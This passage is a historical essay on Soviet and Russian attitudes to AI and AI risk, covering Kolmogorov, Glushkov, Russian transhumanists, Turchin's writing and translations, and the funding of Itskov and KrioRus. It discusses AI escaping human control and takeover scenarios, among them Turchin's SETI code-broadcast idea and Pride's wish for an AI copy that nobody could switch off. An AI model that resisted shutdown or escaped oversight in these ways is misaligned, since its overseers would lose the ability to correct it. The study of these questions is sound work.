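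That would have been a reasonable question, because the machines were supposed to take on considerable control. Germogen Pospelov's "Granite" project, piloted in the 1980s, aimed to join the automated management systems of Soviet industry into one network that would coordinate planning bodies. The former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a program that would think like a chess master. It never played at a competitive level, but he proposed using its method to schedule repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy for periods of 15 and 25 years. In Kirtchik's summary, an intelligent machine would eventually take control "at the point where a human fails" because of overwhelming complexity.

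The tool view may have made this easier to accept, since people who believe that a machine can't want anything have less reason to hesitate before letting it run a port or an economy. But even if the machine wanted nothing, a badly specified task could lead to disaster if managers no longer understood the system well enough to correct it.

The Soviet AI field was small. Kirtchik reports that 30 to 35 people were capable of leading an AI project in 1975 and that about 250 people worked on AI in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand. The field was not especially isolated. In 1975, 220 foreign scientists came to Tbilisi for the main international AI conference, and its committee included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of American AI. But the official AI programme did not include everyone whose work now counts as AI. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis,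 whose theory of statistical learning later became famous, belonged to neither of the Academy's AI bodies. The tool view may have been less common among such outsiders, whom Kirtchik did not set out to study.

### Kolmogorov's lecture

Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet mathematician of the time, rejected the claim that machines could never think. He gave a lecture called "Automata and life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. He argued that if we define thinking by what a system can do, so that anything able to discuss current science or literature intelligently counts as thinking, we have to admit that people could in principle create living and thinking beings. Many present-day chatbots would arguably meet that definition.

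In the version of the lecture in Berg and colleagues' collection, Kolmogorov answered several objections. Some argued from mathematical logic that any formal system leaves certain questions unanswered and only a human can answer them. Kolmogorov replied that this credits humans with an infinite supply of truth, and that by the same standard humans can't think either. Others said the brain has too many cells for anyone to model. He thought conscious thought might need far fewer elements than the whole brain has. He said a slalom racer takes in and processes much more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking.

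Kolmogorov also questioned the idea that a machine's purposes must come from its designer. He argued that cybernetics should not restrict itself to systems whose aims are set in advance, because living things acquired their aims through evolution, and those aims change as evolution continues. Anyone imitating life with automata would have to take this into account. He was interested in whether people could create new life as highly organised as themselves but quite unlike them. He was describing machines as agents, in Moscow, more than forty years before the RTD was founded.

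He was not afraid of it. He mentioned a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity, called it interesting and witty, and then complained that science fiction writers imagine aliens too much like ourselves. At the end of the lecture he discussed a different fear, which people feel at the thought that science could describe them completely, or even "encode" them and send them somewhere by telegraph. He called it senseless to fear being simulated and thought people should take pleasure in being able to create such complex things. The telegraph example is close to mind uploading, but he used it to defend a materialist view of human beings, not to propose a way to avoid death.

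Kolmogorov did not expect thinking machines soon. In his theses, he warned that popular writers exaggerated the achievements of cybernetics, and Kirtchik quotes him as saying that in practice he was "a big sceptic". He made fun of programs that supposedly composed music. With the settings he described, such a program would either repeat a stored song or produce a jumble.

In a letter to Aksel Berg, the admiral who headed the Academy's cybernetics council, Kolmogorov wrote that he expected his theses to cause great arguments. A popular magazine was about to print a summary, and its editors had agreed with Kolmogorov to listen to the president of the Academy if the president found this unacceptable. The summary came out that autumn. Kolmogorov also described his ideas in the letter as not at all new and "shared by many of us", which is a reason to be cautious about calling the tool view a consensus.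 He had a reason to make his ideas sound harmless, but Berg knew the field and could have contradicted him.

Berg wrote in 1962 that machines "do not think and never will". The philosopher Ernst Kol'man argued in a published reply to Kolmogorov that automata, however advanced, would remain "part of technology", something that society puts between itself and nature. He conceded that scientists might one day describe emotions and will well enough to reproduce them, but called this a hypothesis far from reality. He also quoted a 1950s encyclopedia article in which Kolmogorov himself had written that even the most complex machines only carry out auxiliary operations for purposes that people have set. Kolmogorov had evidently changed his mind since then, or felt freer to say what he thought. The view that machines are only tools later prevailed in official AI research, but in the early 1960s it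 was still publicly disputed.

### Glushkov and the uploaded personality

Viktor Glushkov (1923–82) directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv and is best known for OGAS, a plan to run the Soviet economy through a national computer network. According to *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), a magazine article based largely on a book by Peters, Glushkov believed people would one day be able to upload personalities from the brain to a supercomputer. Reynolds connects this belief with the cosmist desire for immortality.

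This is second-hand evidence, and Reynolds gives neither a quotation nor a date. The link with cosmism may be the journalist's interpretation. But if the report is accurate, Glushkov believed that a computer could hold a person, and therefore a mind, while serving on the Academy's AI bodies under Germogen Pospelov, who said that a machine has no intellect of its own. That belief would also make Glushkov a much closer predecessor of Russia 2045 than any of the AI researchers who held the tool view.

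Glushkov's experience with OGAS may explain Soviet optimism better than his views on the mind do. He wanted to connect about 20,000 large computers at factories and other sites to regional centres and a hub in Moscow. The project would have taken 30 years and about 300,000 operators. The plan went to the Politburo in 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, forced through an alternative that allowed the computers but not the connections between them. Reynolds, following Peters, blames ministries that benefited from the existing waste and feared losing their power. For Glushkov, the difficulty was getting people to give machines enough control, so anyone in his position had little reason to think about how to take it back.

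### Did the transhumanists inherit the tool view?

The transhumanists who hoped to upload their minds can't have held the tool view, and Pride and Medvedev openly rejected it in 2008. This seriously weakens the explanation based on Soviet schooling, at least the version in which machines seemed safe because they couldn't think.

The philosopher David Dubrovsky is an even better test than Pride because he took part in the Soviet debates. In 1968, he and Ilyenkov argued in a leading philosophy journal about whether the mind is a function of the brain, as Dubrovsky held, or a product of social activity. More than forty years later, Dubrovsky was defending Russia 2045. In his essay on cybernetic immortality, he relies on the same principle as Shchukin, that a function can run on different materials, and credits it to Alan Turing. Russia 2045 therefore drew on the side of the Soviet tradition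 that opposed Ilyenkov.

Dubrovsky took the phrase "cybernetic immortality" from a manifesto by Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-trained computer scientist (not Alexey Turchin). He criticised the engineer Alexander Bolonkin for assuming that copying all the information in a brain onto a chip would produce an immortal person. He objected that this would be like writing a person down in a book, because the copy would have no consciousness. He thought the real task was to reproduce the self-organising processes that give someone a point of view and a will.

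Dubrovsky thought researchers might manage this without copying the brain, by analysing consciousness and building models of it, and he named AI as one of the fields that could soon make a breakthrough. Such a machine would have a self and a will, and his argument doesn't require them to have belonged to a human being first. Yet his list of what might destroy humanity includes insoluble global crises, internal conflicts, nuclear war, genetic mutations, changes in conditions on Earth and events in space, but not AI. He had completely given up the view of AI as a tool, so something else must explain why he left it out.

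In *The twenty-first century*, Bolonkin (1999) warned of a danger that would threaten humanity in 20 to 30 years, which he said was not nuclear war or a collision with comets. He very probably meant "the advent of the non-biological civilization", which the article's subtitle refers to. If so, a former Soviet engineer who believed in uploading was worried about machines replacing humanity before the RTD was founded. A single case doesn't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that neither a Soviet education nor the hope of uploading was enough to rule out the worry.

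Kirtchik finds that after 1987, when the Academy gave AI its own council and separated it from cybernetics, researchers moved away from AI as a control system towards "intelligent systems", a more ordinary kind of information technology. The Soviet Union collapsed within a few years, so by 2003 there was no Soviet AI programme for the RTD to take its opinions from, though older members could have remembered Soviet views.

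Confidence in planned control is a more plausible Soviet inheritance. Pride and Medvedev's AI manager for the planet's nanomachines resembles Glushkov's network and Botvinnik's 25-year plans. In all three, complexity is the problem and a controlling machine is the answer. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, and plenty of Americans have had similar ideas, but someone could fully accept that machines can think and still hold this part of the Soviet outlook.

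### Soviet alarm

Soviet scientists were capable of warning about the end of civilisation. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow, used a climate model to simulate the aftermath of a nuclear war. They found that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make the continents drastically colder. This "nuclear winter" would threaten people far from any explosion. Their results supported those that American researchers published the same year.

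Dmitry Pospelov's AI laboratory was in the same Computing Centre. Nikita Moiseyev, who promoted the nuclear winter research, also prominently championed cybernetic planning, and in a 1984 book he described the economy as a mechanism that could have a kind of autopilot. He evidently saw no conflict between such planning and the nuclear winter research. Scientists had used computers to discover the danger of nuclear winter, and that danger came from governments with nuclear weapons. So technocratic optimism did not prevent concern about existential risk in general, though it may have made people less likely to look for such a risk in computers.

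Some Soviet fiction, including Dneprov's, also depicted machines that turn on their makers. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer releases a metal crab that builds copies of itself from whatever metal it can find. He wants the copies to compete until they evolve into a weapon. When they run out of metal, the largest kills him for the metal in his teeth. In "Suema", from the same year, a machine that can improve itself decides to dissect its inventor to learn how he works.

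These plots follow nearly the same reasoning that Omohundro set out half a century later. The crab kills the engineer because it needs metal and he has some, not because it hates him or wants freedom. The introduction to the English version of "The Game" says that Dneprov wanted to show how discoveries can harm civilisation in the hands of bad or irresponsible people. The engineer is irresponsible, but misuse doesn't fully describe the story, because the weapon he made kills him before anyone can use it. Dneprov wrote both this story and, three years later, "The Game", so he apparently didn't think a machine had to understand anything to be deadly.

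Elektronik, a much friendlier machine, became more popular. He is a robot boy in a children's book by Yevgeny Veltistov and a later three-part film, and he goes to school with Soviet children who are training to be programmers. Zaitsev (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Culturological Problem*, stresses that Elektronik is a socialist robot whose inventor is a socialist professor. He has a personality and makes friends, so he is not a tool. He turns out well because a good society made him and brought him up. A reader who absorbed this picture would find the orthogonality thesis harder to accept than the idea of a thinking machine.

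### The tool view in recent Russian academic writing

Zaitsev, who teaches at Omsk State University, thinks the Soviet view is worth recovering. He contrasts it with a "techno-apocalypse" that he associates with the belief that AI is superior to the human mind, and he calls fears of a machine uprising irrational. But he also writes that software is turning from a tool into a goal, while its users become the tool. His example is Windows 10, which installed updates whether or not its users wanted them. As with Ilyenkov, the problem he describes is between people, in this case a company and its customers.

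Russian academics who have written about transhumanism since 2023 don't generally rely on the tool view. In *Трансгуманизм о возможности реального бессмертия* ("Transhumanism on the possibility of real immortality", 2024), Gubanov and Cheremnykh argue that people can achieve immortality in this world. In another article that year they defend the "neohuman", which is hard to reconcile with the belief that only living brains think. In his 2025 talk, Medvedev treated AI as a rival rather than a tool. But these writers are mostly sympathetic to transhumanism, so they are the academics least likely to hold the tool view. It may be much more common among Russian engineers, lawyers and philosophers who have no interest in immortality.

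The Academy's journal marked Glushkov's centenary with an article by V. A. Kitov (2023), which honours him as a pioneer of computing and the initiator of the national network. The Soviet plan to manage a whole country by computer still has admirers in the Academy, but people can take pride in it whether or not they believe machines can think.

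## Russian translations and writing on AI risk

Distance from the English-language debate can explain the movement's silence only until Russians could read the arguments, which seems to have happened by about 2008, when the RTD was five years old. Alexey Turchin, himself an RTD member, did the most to make the arguments available to them.

### When Russians could read the arguments

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, discussed machine intelligence as a possible danger to humanity alongside nuclear war and nanotechnology. He had finished a first version in 2001. Turchin's undated Russian translation is on a science website with a section on philosophy and synergetics (the study of self-organising systems). It was probably available by 2008, because the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* lists it while describing him as still working on a book that had a foreword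 by that year. However, somebody may have added the translation to the profile later.

The same profile lists Turchin's translation of Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk. Turchin seems to have worked from a draft. Tatyana Sergeeva, a master's student at Moscow State University, cited his translation in *Философия Ника Бострома* ("The philosophy of Nick Bostrom", 2020). She gave no publisher, only the name and location of Yudkowsky's institute. Those details match the heading of Yudkowsky's draft of 31 August 2006, which is on the same Russian website as the Bostrom translation. Russians may have been able to read the chapter in their own language before the Oxford volume came out in English.

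Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Brundage reviewed it for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The Moscow publisher Mann, Ivanov and Ferber published a Russian edition under the main title "Artificial Intelligence". LiveLib, a Russian site for readers, dates it to 2015, while Sergeeva cites a 2016 edition. According to the blurb on LiveLib, machines could become very powerful and even escape human control, so a shopper could learn the main claim without buying the book.

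Yudkowsky wrote most of the core essays on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, between 2006 and 2009. The Russian translations are harder to date because volunteers produced them piecemeal.

The most recent and bluntest text is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), which argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would develop goals that conflict with ours and would easily win the conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives 16 September as the release date. The book's official website has a Russian section, and one volunteer was translating its online supplements before his copy had arrived.

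| Text | In English | In Russian | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper on existential risks | 2001–2002 | Probably by 2008 | Up to about seven years |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI | Draft 2006, book 2008 | Probably by 2008 | About two years at most |
| Core LessWrong essays | Mostly 2006–2009 | Piecemeal, with no firm date | Unknown |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2015 or 2016 | One or two years |
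| *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* | September 2025 | Online material from about the time of release, no known print edition | Probably weeks for the online material |

The longest translation delay covers the RTD's first five years, so a member who read no English could easily have missed the argument in 2003. The language barrier explains much less after that. AI escaping human control is missing from the accounts of the New York congress, which met about five years after Turchin's translations. It is also missing from Itskov's 2017 article, which came out a year or two after the Russian *Superintelligence*.

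These dates don't show how many people read the translations, though. Readers had to look for Turchin's versions on specialist websites, whereas *Superintelligence* had a commercial publisher. So 2015 may be a better estimate than 2008 of when transhumanists who weren't already interested were likely to come across the argument by chance. The movement had passed its peak by 2015, so the language explanation is more plausible if we use that date.

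Even people who read the early translations could have drawn a different lesson. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Bostrom considers the view that a good future should include many of the people now alive. On that view, he writes, the deaths of 150,000 people a day are already part of a catastrophe. A cryonicist could have read this as support for what the movement was already doing. In another footnote, however, he says that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research on existential risks but would do little for world peace.

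### Alexey Turchin's books and warnings

Turchin was the main exception to the movement's lack of concern about AI. According to his Lifeboat profile, he was an active participant in the RTD and had studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. He did all of Lifeboat's Russian translations. Besides the two texts above, he translated a work on the systematic errors people make in judging risk and two on the probability of doomsday. He also wrote a novel about an attempt to create a world without suffering.

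Bostrom wrote a foreword to Alexei Turchin's book *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, which is about the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed the foreword as *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Bostrom 2008), presumably a mistranslation, since the Russian phrase for "introductory remarks" can also mean a parenthetical word in grammar. The foreword is much better evidence of contact than Bostrom's later place on Russia 2045's list of experts, because he contributed to a Russian book on the subject.

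The listing also names the book's series editors, I. V. Sledzevsky and "V. Prajd", who is almost certainly Valeria Pride. In the same year, she and Medvedev wrote about strong AI without treating it as a threat. Pride may not have read the book closely, but she must have known that a colleague was writing about human extinction and that Bostrom took him seriously, so ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for her lack of alarm.

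Turchin also had his own ideas about AI. In *Is SETI dangerous?*, an article on the search for radio signals from extraterrestrial intelligence, he argues that a civilisation that had built an AI could broadcast parts of its source code into space. The message would begin with a video in which the aliens explain their language and promise great benefits to anyone who runs the code. Naive civilisations would run it, and the AI would eliminate them. The scenario is far-fetched, but the AI in it is clearly an agent with its own goals and does not contain a person's mind.

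His 2013 book with Batin, *Futurology: 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?*, presents the future as a choice between the two outcomes in its title, much as the RTD's manifesto had done. Global catastrophe covers much more than AI, but Batin's co-author had translated Yudkowsky, so Batin almost certainly knew that some people expected AI to cause the catastrophe.

Turchin later did much of his work in English. In 2018 he announced an article that divided the prevention of global catastrophes into a Plan A for averting them and a Plan B for surviving them. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger listed the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and argued that different types of risk dominate at different levels of AI's power. Denkenberger worked in the United States, while Turchin gave Batin's life-extension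 foundation as his affiliation.

Turchin's strangest project is a letter to a future AI, which he updates regularly. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* describes the five kinds of argument he uses to persuade it to spare humanity:

- Cooperating with people would help the AI achieve almost any goal.
- It can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation where people are testing how benevolent it is.
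- Some philosophical problems might occupy it for ever.
- It would do well to join a "great universal deal" among minds that care for each other, because any alien AIs it meets will judge it by its past behaviour.
- Humans are worth more to it alive than as a small supply of atoms.

He thinks the danger would come from an AI that is superintelligent but not yet fully developed. He told proto.life that a catastrophe could come in as little as ten years, although he thought it would more likely take more than a hundred. He gave the letter about a one per cent chance of making such an AI friendly.

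Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University in New York, objected that an AI only does what its programmers tell it to do. If it became destructive, he said, "it's probably not willful". Germogen Pospelov and the Soviet AI establishment held much the same view of programmers' control in 1985, though Holler presumably reached it independently. But a destructive AI would be no less deadly for lacking intent. Holler also thought that an AI which knew it was in a simulation would have less reason to spare the simulation's inhabitants, since they would be mere code.

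While writing to the AI, Turchin was also collecting as much data about himself as he could, hoping that a later civilisation could use it to recreate him. He therefore saw machines both as possible vessels for people and as possible killers. His case shows that one person can easily hold both ideas, but it doesn't refute the vessel explanation, which is about what most members noticed. A desire for immortality is also easy to combine with concern about AI risk, since a person who expects to live for centuries has more to lose from a catastrophe.

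Turchin also affects the count of worried members. If about one transhumanist in fifty takes up AI risk, he alone is enough to make the RTD's count consistent with chance. But his concern doesn't explain the lack of it in Russia 2045, which was nominally far larger.

### A newsletter about Russia for readers abroad

In September 2019 Turchin published *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2019*, the first issue of a newsletter on Russian disasters and existential risks. He argued that Russia was prone to technological catastrophes because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk. He wrote that most work on preventing global catastrophes was happening elsewhere, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that even the best policies there might not help if the catastrophe began in another country.

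He wrote in English to inform Western readers. When a reader asked whether he had translated a later issue from Russian, he answered that 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read English and probably knew most of the news already. His friends aren't a random sample of Russians, or even of transhumanists, but they were the people he was most likely to recruit. If he was roughly right, language was a minor obstacle for them.

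Only one of the first issue's seven items was about AI. The others covered a fire aboard a nuclear submarine, wind turbines, forest fires, the death of an astronomer, biological weapons and a nuclear accident. Russians concerned about humanity's survival had plenty of more immediate dangers to worry about, so AI may have received less attention than it did in California.

According to the item on AI, Sberbank, the largest state-owned bank, had said AI could be humanity's last invention. The bank had also invited Bostrom to its conference. Its chairman, German Gref, spoke first at President Putin's meeting on national AI strategy in May 2019. The subject had therefore reached people far more powerful than any transhumanist. At the bank's conference that November, foreign researchers discussed general AI and speakers mentioned ethics, but Turchin reported that nobody raised the problem of making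 an AI's goals match human ones.

A year later Gref asked Putin whether machines might rise up and dominate humanity. According to *RXN 7 Russian x-risks newsletter fall 2020* (2020), Putin replied that "people will control these machines". He admitted that AI carried risks and compared it with nuclear energy, whose effects depend on how people use it. In making this comparison, he assumed that AI would stay under control, which is the point in dispute. But Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, had put the question to the president in public, so by 2020 the idea that machines might dominate humanity was no longer obscure and foreign.

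### Harry Potter and the St Petersburg meetup

By then a second group of Russian speakers had taken an interest in AI risk. They came to it mostly through LessWrong and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) rather than through cryonics.

Their largest project was to print *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. Samin, who organised the crowdfunding, calls it the most successful campaign of its kind in Russian history. It paid for 21,000 three-volume copies, or 63,000 books.

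The novel teaches habits of reasoning and isn't about AI, so the print run is little evidence of how many Russians worried about AI. The print run does show that volunteers could raise money in Russia and distribute Yudkowsky's writing on a large scale. In May 2026 Samin also published data on what Russian olympiad winners thought of the novel. Mathematically gifted teenagers are an obvious audience for anyone hoping to find future AI researchers.

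Samin is worried about AI. He runs two small AI safety nonprofits and has given more than $60,000 to MIRI. He also started a project to translate the British charity 80,000 Hours' guide to socially useful careers. In 2026 he posted about a party for people signing up for cryonics and a calculator for deciding whether to sign up. Like Turchin, he is interested in avoiding death and also fears AI.

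*The Less Wrong Interview, 2018* records one engineer's response to the argument about AI risk. At a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University in St Petersburg, a representative of the Russian effective altruism society questioned Ash Vardanian, who had left physics to write software for AI. Vardanian was about to attend a summer school in Prague on the safe development of AI. He said that the school happened to coincide with another trip and that he had no particular mission there.

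Vardanian wasn't afraid of strong AI. He thought it would probably become much smarter than people, and that they could no more guess its plans than a worm could understand human thoughts, so he considered it pointless to discuss. He was more worried about states, religions and businesses misusing weaker AI to increase their power.

His answer fits the list of six beliefs well. He accepted that a machine might far surpass people and didn't claim that people could control it, but he rejected the belief that anyone could do something useful about it now. He took the worm comparison as a reason to stop talking about the subject, though it could equally be a reason not to build such a machine.

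The interviewer knew the literature and brought up Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk's warnings, a well-known technical paper on AI safety and an open letter that hundreds of scientists had signed in 2015. When asked whether he had read Bostrom's book, Vardanian said, "I hardly read any fiction." Distance from the English-language debate can't explain his reaction, since he worked in the field and was on his way to a conference about the problem.

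He also praised "the Soviet approach", which meant thoroughly understanding a thing and one's responsibilities before starting work on it. He contrasted this with a playful Western habit of experimenting first, and said nobody would let an intern at a nuclear power plant press all the buttons. This attitude, if inherited, would encourage caution about AI, which complicates the idea that Soviet attitudes to technology simply made people optimistic. However, one engineer's view isn't evidence of what Soviet habits were.

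### Whether translations reach anyone new

People who translate AI safety material disagree about whether it is worth the effort. In one online discussion, a volunteer who had translated the LessWrong essays into Slovak said that the translation had achieved nothing. The handful of Slovaks who came to at least one meetup had all found the community on the internet and hadn't read the translation. He suspected that almost everyone who could debate AI safety meaningfully could already read English without trouble. Another participant recalled that most students at his university, especially the most productive ones, already read in English.

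Others replied that even fluent readers may prefer their own language when they aren't working, which is perhaps when they are most open to a new subject. This seems right for books people read for pleasure, like the Harry Potter novel. Translation also matters more for officials, journalists and parents than for programmers. Slovakia's experience may not carry over to Russian, which has far more readers.

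Another problem is that some of the originals are hard to read. The Russian translator of the online supplements to Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained about the supplements' long sentences and split one into three. He thought much writing on AI safety had the same fault. Translations can therefore be hard to read even when they have been available for years.

The Slovak result helps explain why concern in Russia didn't rise sharply after 2008. If the people most likely to care had already read the arguments in English, a translation would have added little. But then language is also a weaker explanation for their lack of concern before 2008.

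### Recent work by Russian scholars

Russian academics now discuss AI as an existential risk in some detail, often treating it as Bostrom's idea. Sergeeva presented her 2020 paper in a conference section on the history of foreign philosophy. She accurately explained his warnings that an AI's slow early progress could be deceptive and that people might be no more able to control a superior mind than animals are to control people. In Kazakhstan, Sagikyzy, Savchuk and Ryakova published a Russian-language study of his philosophy, *Будущее человека и человечества в философии Ника Бострома* ("The future of the human being and humanity in the philosophy of Nick Bostrom", 2021).

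The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the subject more urgent. In *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial intelligence in society", 2023), the mathematician Alexei Semenov, a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reviewed public documents expressing concern about AI. His general view was that revolutions in information technology extend the human personality. This is close to the "exocortex" that Pride and Medvedev had expected fifteen years earlier. Both ideas make AI look more like a part of us than a rival.

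Scholars have since taken quite different positions. In *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) call the fear that AI will subjugate humanity "technological hysteria". They quote at length from an interview in which the American computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he found AI's progress terrifying and expected it to leave humans far behind. They reply that technologies don't enslave anyone by themselves, because whoever controls a technology decides what it does. They fear governments, corporations and a group of powerful people they call globalists, and they suspect that much of the alarm in 2023 was a campaign to raise the price of technology shares.

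Like Ilyenkov, Grinin and colleagues trace every danger from machines back to people and assume that somebody will always be in control. They come close to seeing the difficulty when they warn that people may notice the dangers of AI too late to change much, and they want regulation well in advance. They had certainly encountered the fear of AI, but they rejected it for reasons with a long history in Russia.

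Anna Belobragina, a philosopher at Moscow's National Research University of Electronic Technology, treats loss of control as a real possibility. In *«Цифровой гуманизм» как способ преодоления экзистенциальных рисков использования искусственного интеллекта* (on "digital humanism" as a way to overcome AI's existential risks, 2025), she follows Bostrom in listing ways a superintelligence could become dangerous. People could copy it many times, its abilities could leap unexpectedly, and people might be unable to predict its thinking. It could also begin to set its own goals, and she considers this change from tool to autonomous agent decisive.

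She also describes the work of Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who argues that people can't state their goals completely enough to hand them to a powerful machine. Under his three principles, the machine's only purpose should be to fulfil human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people correct it.

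Belobragina's own solution is less precise. It draws on digital humanism, a movement that began among German-speaking scholars and holds that people should shape technology according to human values. She hopes to study which values people hold and then teach them to AI, and she says that philosophers should preserve faith that humanity can keep AI under control. She doesn't explain how engineers would make a machine adopt the values, which is the hard part of the problem. Her paper still clearly expresses concern about AI risk in the sense used here.

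She partly blames transhumanism for the danger, because it treats AI at its highest stage as a separate form of life. That description fits what Pride and Medvedev wrote in 2008 much better than Russia 2045's programme.

### Books without jobs or colleagues

A Russian who accepted the argument after 2008 had the texts but few opportunities in Russia to act on them. Turchin's list of the countries doing most of the work didn't include Russia. His co-author on AI catastrophes was American, Vardanian went to Prague for a summer school, and Samin's donations went to an institute in California. Within Russia, there was a meetup in St Petersburg, and organisers in Moscow announced an event on the near-term risks of AI, with talks mainly in Russian and one in English from Hong Kong, but a few meetings didn't provide paid work or supervision.

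The shortage of jobs and colleagues explains some of the gap better than language does. It can explain why the few Russians worried about AI wrote books, newsletters and letters to machines instead of founding research institutes. It is also consistent with donations, and later people, leaving the country.

The lack of jobs in AI safety doesn't explain why the movement's leaders were so calm. Pride, Medvedev and Itskov could have mentioned the danger in an article or a programme without working in the field, just as they had frozen their relatives without an established cryonics industry. People who are worried enough and can find money sometimes create the jobs themselves, as Yudkowsky did when he founded his institute.

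## Who paid for the movement, and for what

Money might explain why Russia had no institute for AI risk, but not why the movement's leaders so rarely mentioned the subject. According to the patron explanation, rich donors fund the problems that matter to them, and researchers follow the salaries. A problem without a donor gets no staff, so nobody writes the proposals that might win over the next donor. In Russia, the donors wanted to live for ever, and nobody funded work on AI risk.

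### What Itskov's money bought

Itskov chose his problem for personal reasons. "I had a midlife crisis at 25," he told Bernstein. He was running a large media business at the time, and he kept imagining himself as an old man who had learned nothing. According to MIT Technology Review (2013), he stopped collecting $20,000 watches. He also considered going into politics but decided that new rules don't change a society.

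The New York congress of June 2013 is his best-documented expense. MIT Technology Review put its cost at $3 million, including payments to speakers, and Bernstein cites the same sum as coming from his personal funds. Gizmodo's *Millionaire in the machine* instead gives $3 million as his expected total spending on the 2045 Initiative by the end of the congress, while The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* gives it as roughly what he had spent promoting his vision. He had already held a congress in Russia the year before, so either the New York event cost somewhat less than $3 million or his total spending was higher.

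It is also unclear how much he could have spent. He told reporters he needed more money than he had but, according to Digital Trends, refused to say how much that was. The Moscow Times article calls him a multimillionaire in the text and a billionaire in a photo caption.

The money paid for two days in a 1,089-seat hall at Lincoln Center, and more than 230 journalists came. The speakers included Ray Kurzweil, several senior brain scientists, and Peter Diamandis, who created the X Prize for technological feats. Itskov also ordered a robotic copy of his own head from the roboticist David Hanson, but it arrived late, and he disliked it so much that he kept it backstage. "He paid a lot of money for it," his spokeswoman said. A Japanese android bust, of a kind that costs about $100,000, did appear on stage.

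There is no sign that any of the $3 million went to work on AI risk, although the subject would have fit in at the congress. The event opened with predictions of climate disasters and overpopulation, and Itskov told The Moscow Times that he wanted to "avoid any scenario that could damage humanity". The field had grown since Bostrom wrote in 2002 about what a million dollars could do for it, but a third of the congress's budget would probably still have made Itskov one of the field's more important donors.

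For the congress, Itskov paid to gather scientists who already worked on what interested him. Two of them, Ed Boyden of MIT and George Church of Harvard, had been at the White House two months earlier for the launch of a $100 million government programme of brain research. Theodore Berger, who was developing memory implants at the University of Southern California, had been talking about replacement parts for the brain for 15 years, and Itskov had begun courting him only a couple of months before the congress. Itskov could have gathered people who worked on AI risk in the same way, since Bostrom was already on his list of experts.

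Itskov hoped to raise several hundred million dollars more. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) describes a planned business in which investors would buy a place at the front of the line for immortality, once the technology matured in the 2040s. This kind of fundraising favours immortality over AI risk, because research that prevents a catastrophe protects everyone equally, whether or not they donated. But the investors would also have needed civilisation to last until the 2040s, so any who took AI risk seriously would have had a selfish reason to fund both.

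### What KrioRus earned

KrioRus had customers rather than a patron. Taipei Times (2010) reported that the company charged $10,000 to preserve a brain or $30,000 for a body, and wanted the money up front. Medvedev said that "when you have a person who is dead as your client", you have to let people pay in advance. At the time, the company had contracts with 30 future clients.

At those prices, KrioRus would have received $1.23 million if all 41 people frozen by May 2015 had paid for whole-body freezing, and $410,000 if all had paid for only the brain. The true figure may be lower because the founders froze their own relatives free or cheaply, although advance payments from living clients would add to it. The company's revenue in 2013 was reportedly 8 million roubles, or about $250,000. Nine years at that rate would have brought in less than $3 million.

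KrioRus has since raised its prices, to $15,000 for a brain by 2020, according to The Moscow Times, and to 1.8 million roubles for a brain and 3.8 million for a body, according to Pride's interview with ForkLog. The contract covers storage and eventual revival, but Pride admitted that the fee won't pay for revival. The company is therefore building up a fund of property, shares and cryptocurrency, partly from what clients leave it in their wills. Because it has to buy liquid nitrogen for decades and then pay for revivals, it has little money to spare for research on anything else.

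Pride did have one idea about money and AI. She wants people to be able to leave a deposit that would automatically pay for the servers of a person's AI copy for centuries, so that nobody could "kill" the copy over an unpaid bill. She talks to an AI copy of Igor, a man whose brain KrioRus stores and whom ForkLog describes as a pioneer of effective altruism, and she regards the copy as a full person. An AI that has its own money and that people feel they have no right to switch off would alarm many readers of Bostrom. Pride's view of the copy as a friend who needs protection is the clearest example of the vessel view.

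### Batin's foundation and Turchin's job

The budget of Batin's Science for Life Extension Foundation is unknown. He talks at length about his career in the interview *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging* but doesn't say what the foundation spent or who funded it. The foundation's filings with the Russian authorities would be the obvious place to look.

Batin comes across in the interview as a campaigner who is always short of funds. In 2007 he set up a Society for Life Extension, which held rallies and petitions and won support from the regional government. As Russian politics became more repressive, these methods stopped working. In 2020 he co-founded another nonprofit, Open Longevity, and he moved to Los Angeles after the war in Ukraine began. Open Longevity paid a laboratory in Istanbul for a year of experiments on flies, but had to suspend the work when the money ran out. Batin says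 America has plenty of money but only lukewarm support for defeating death, whereas in Russia he seems to have had strong support but little money.

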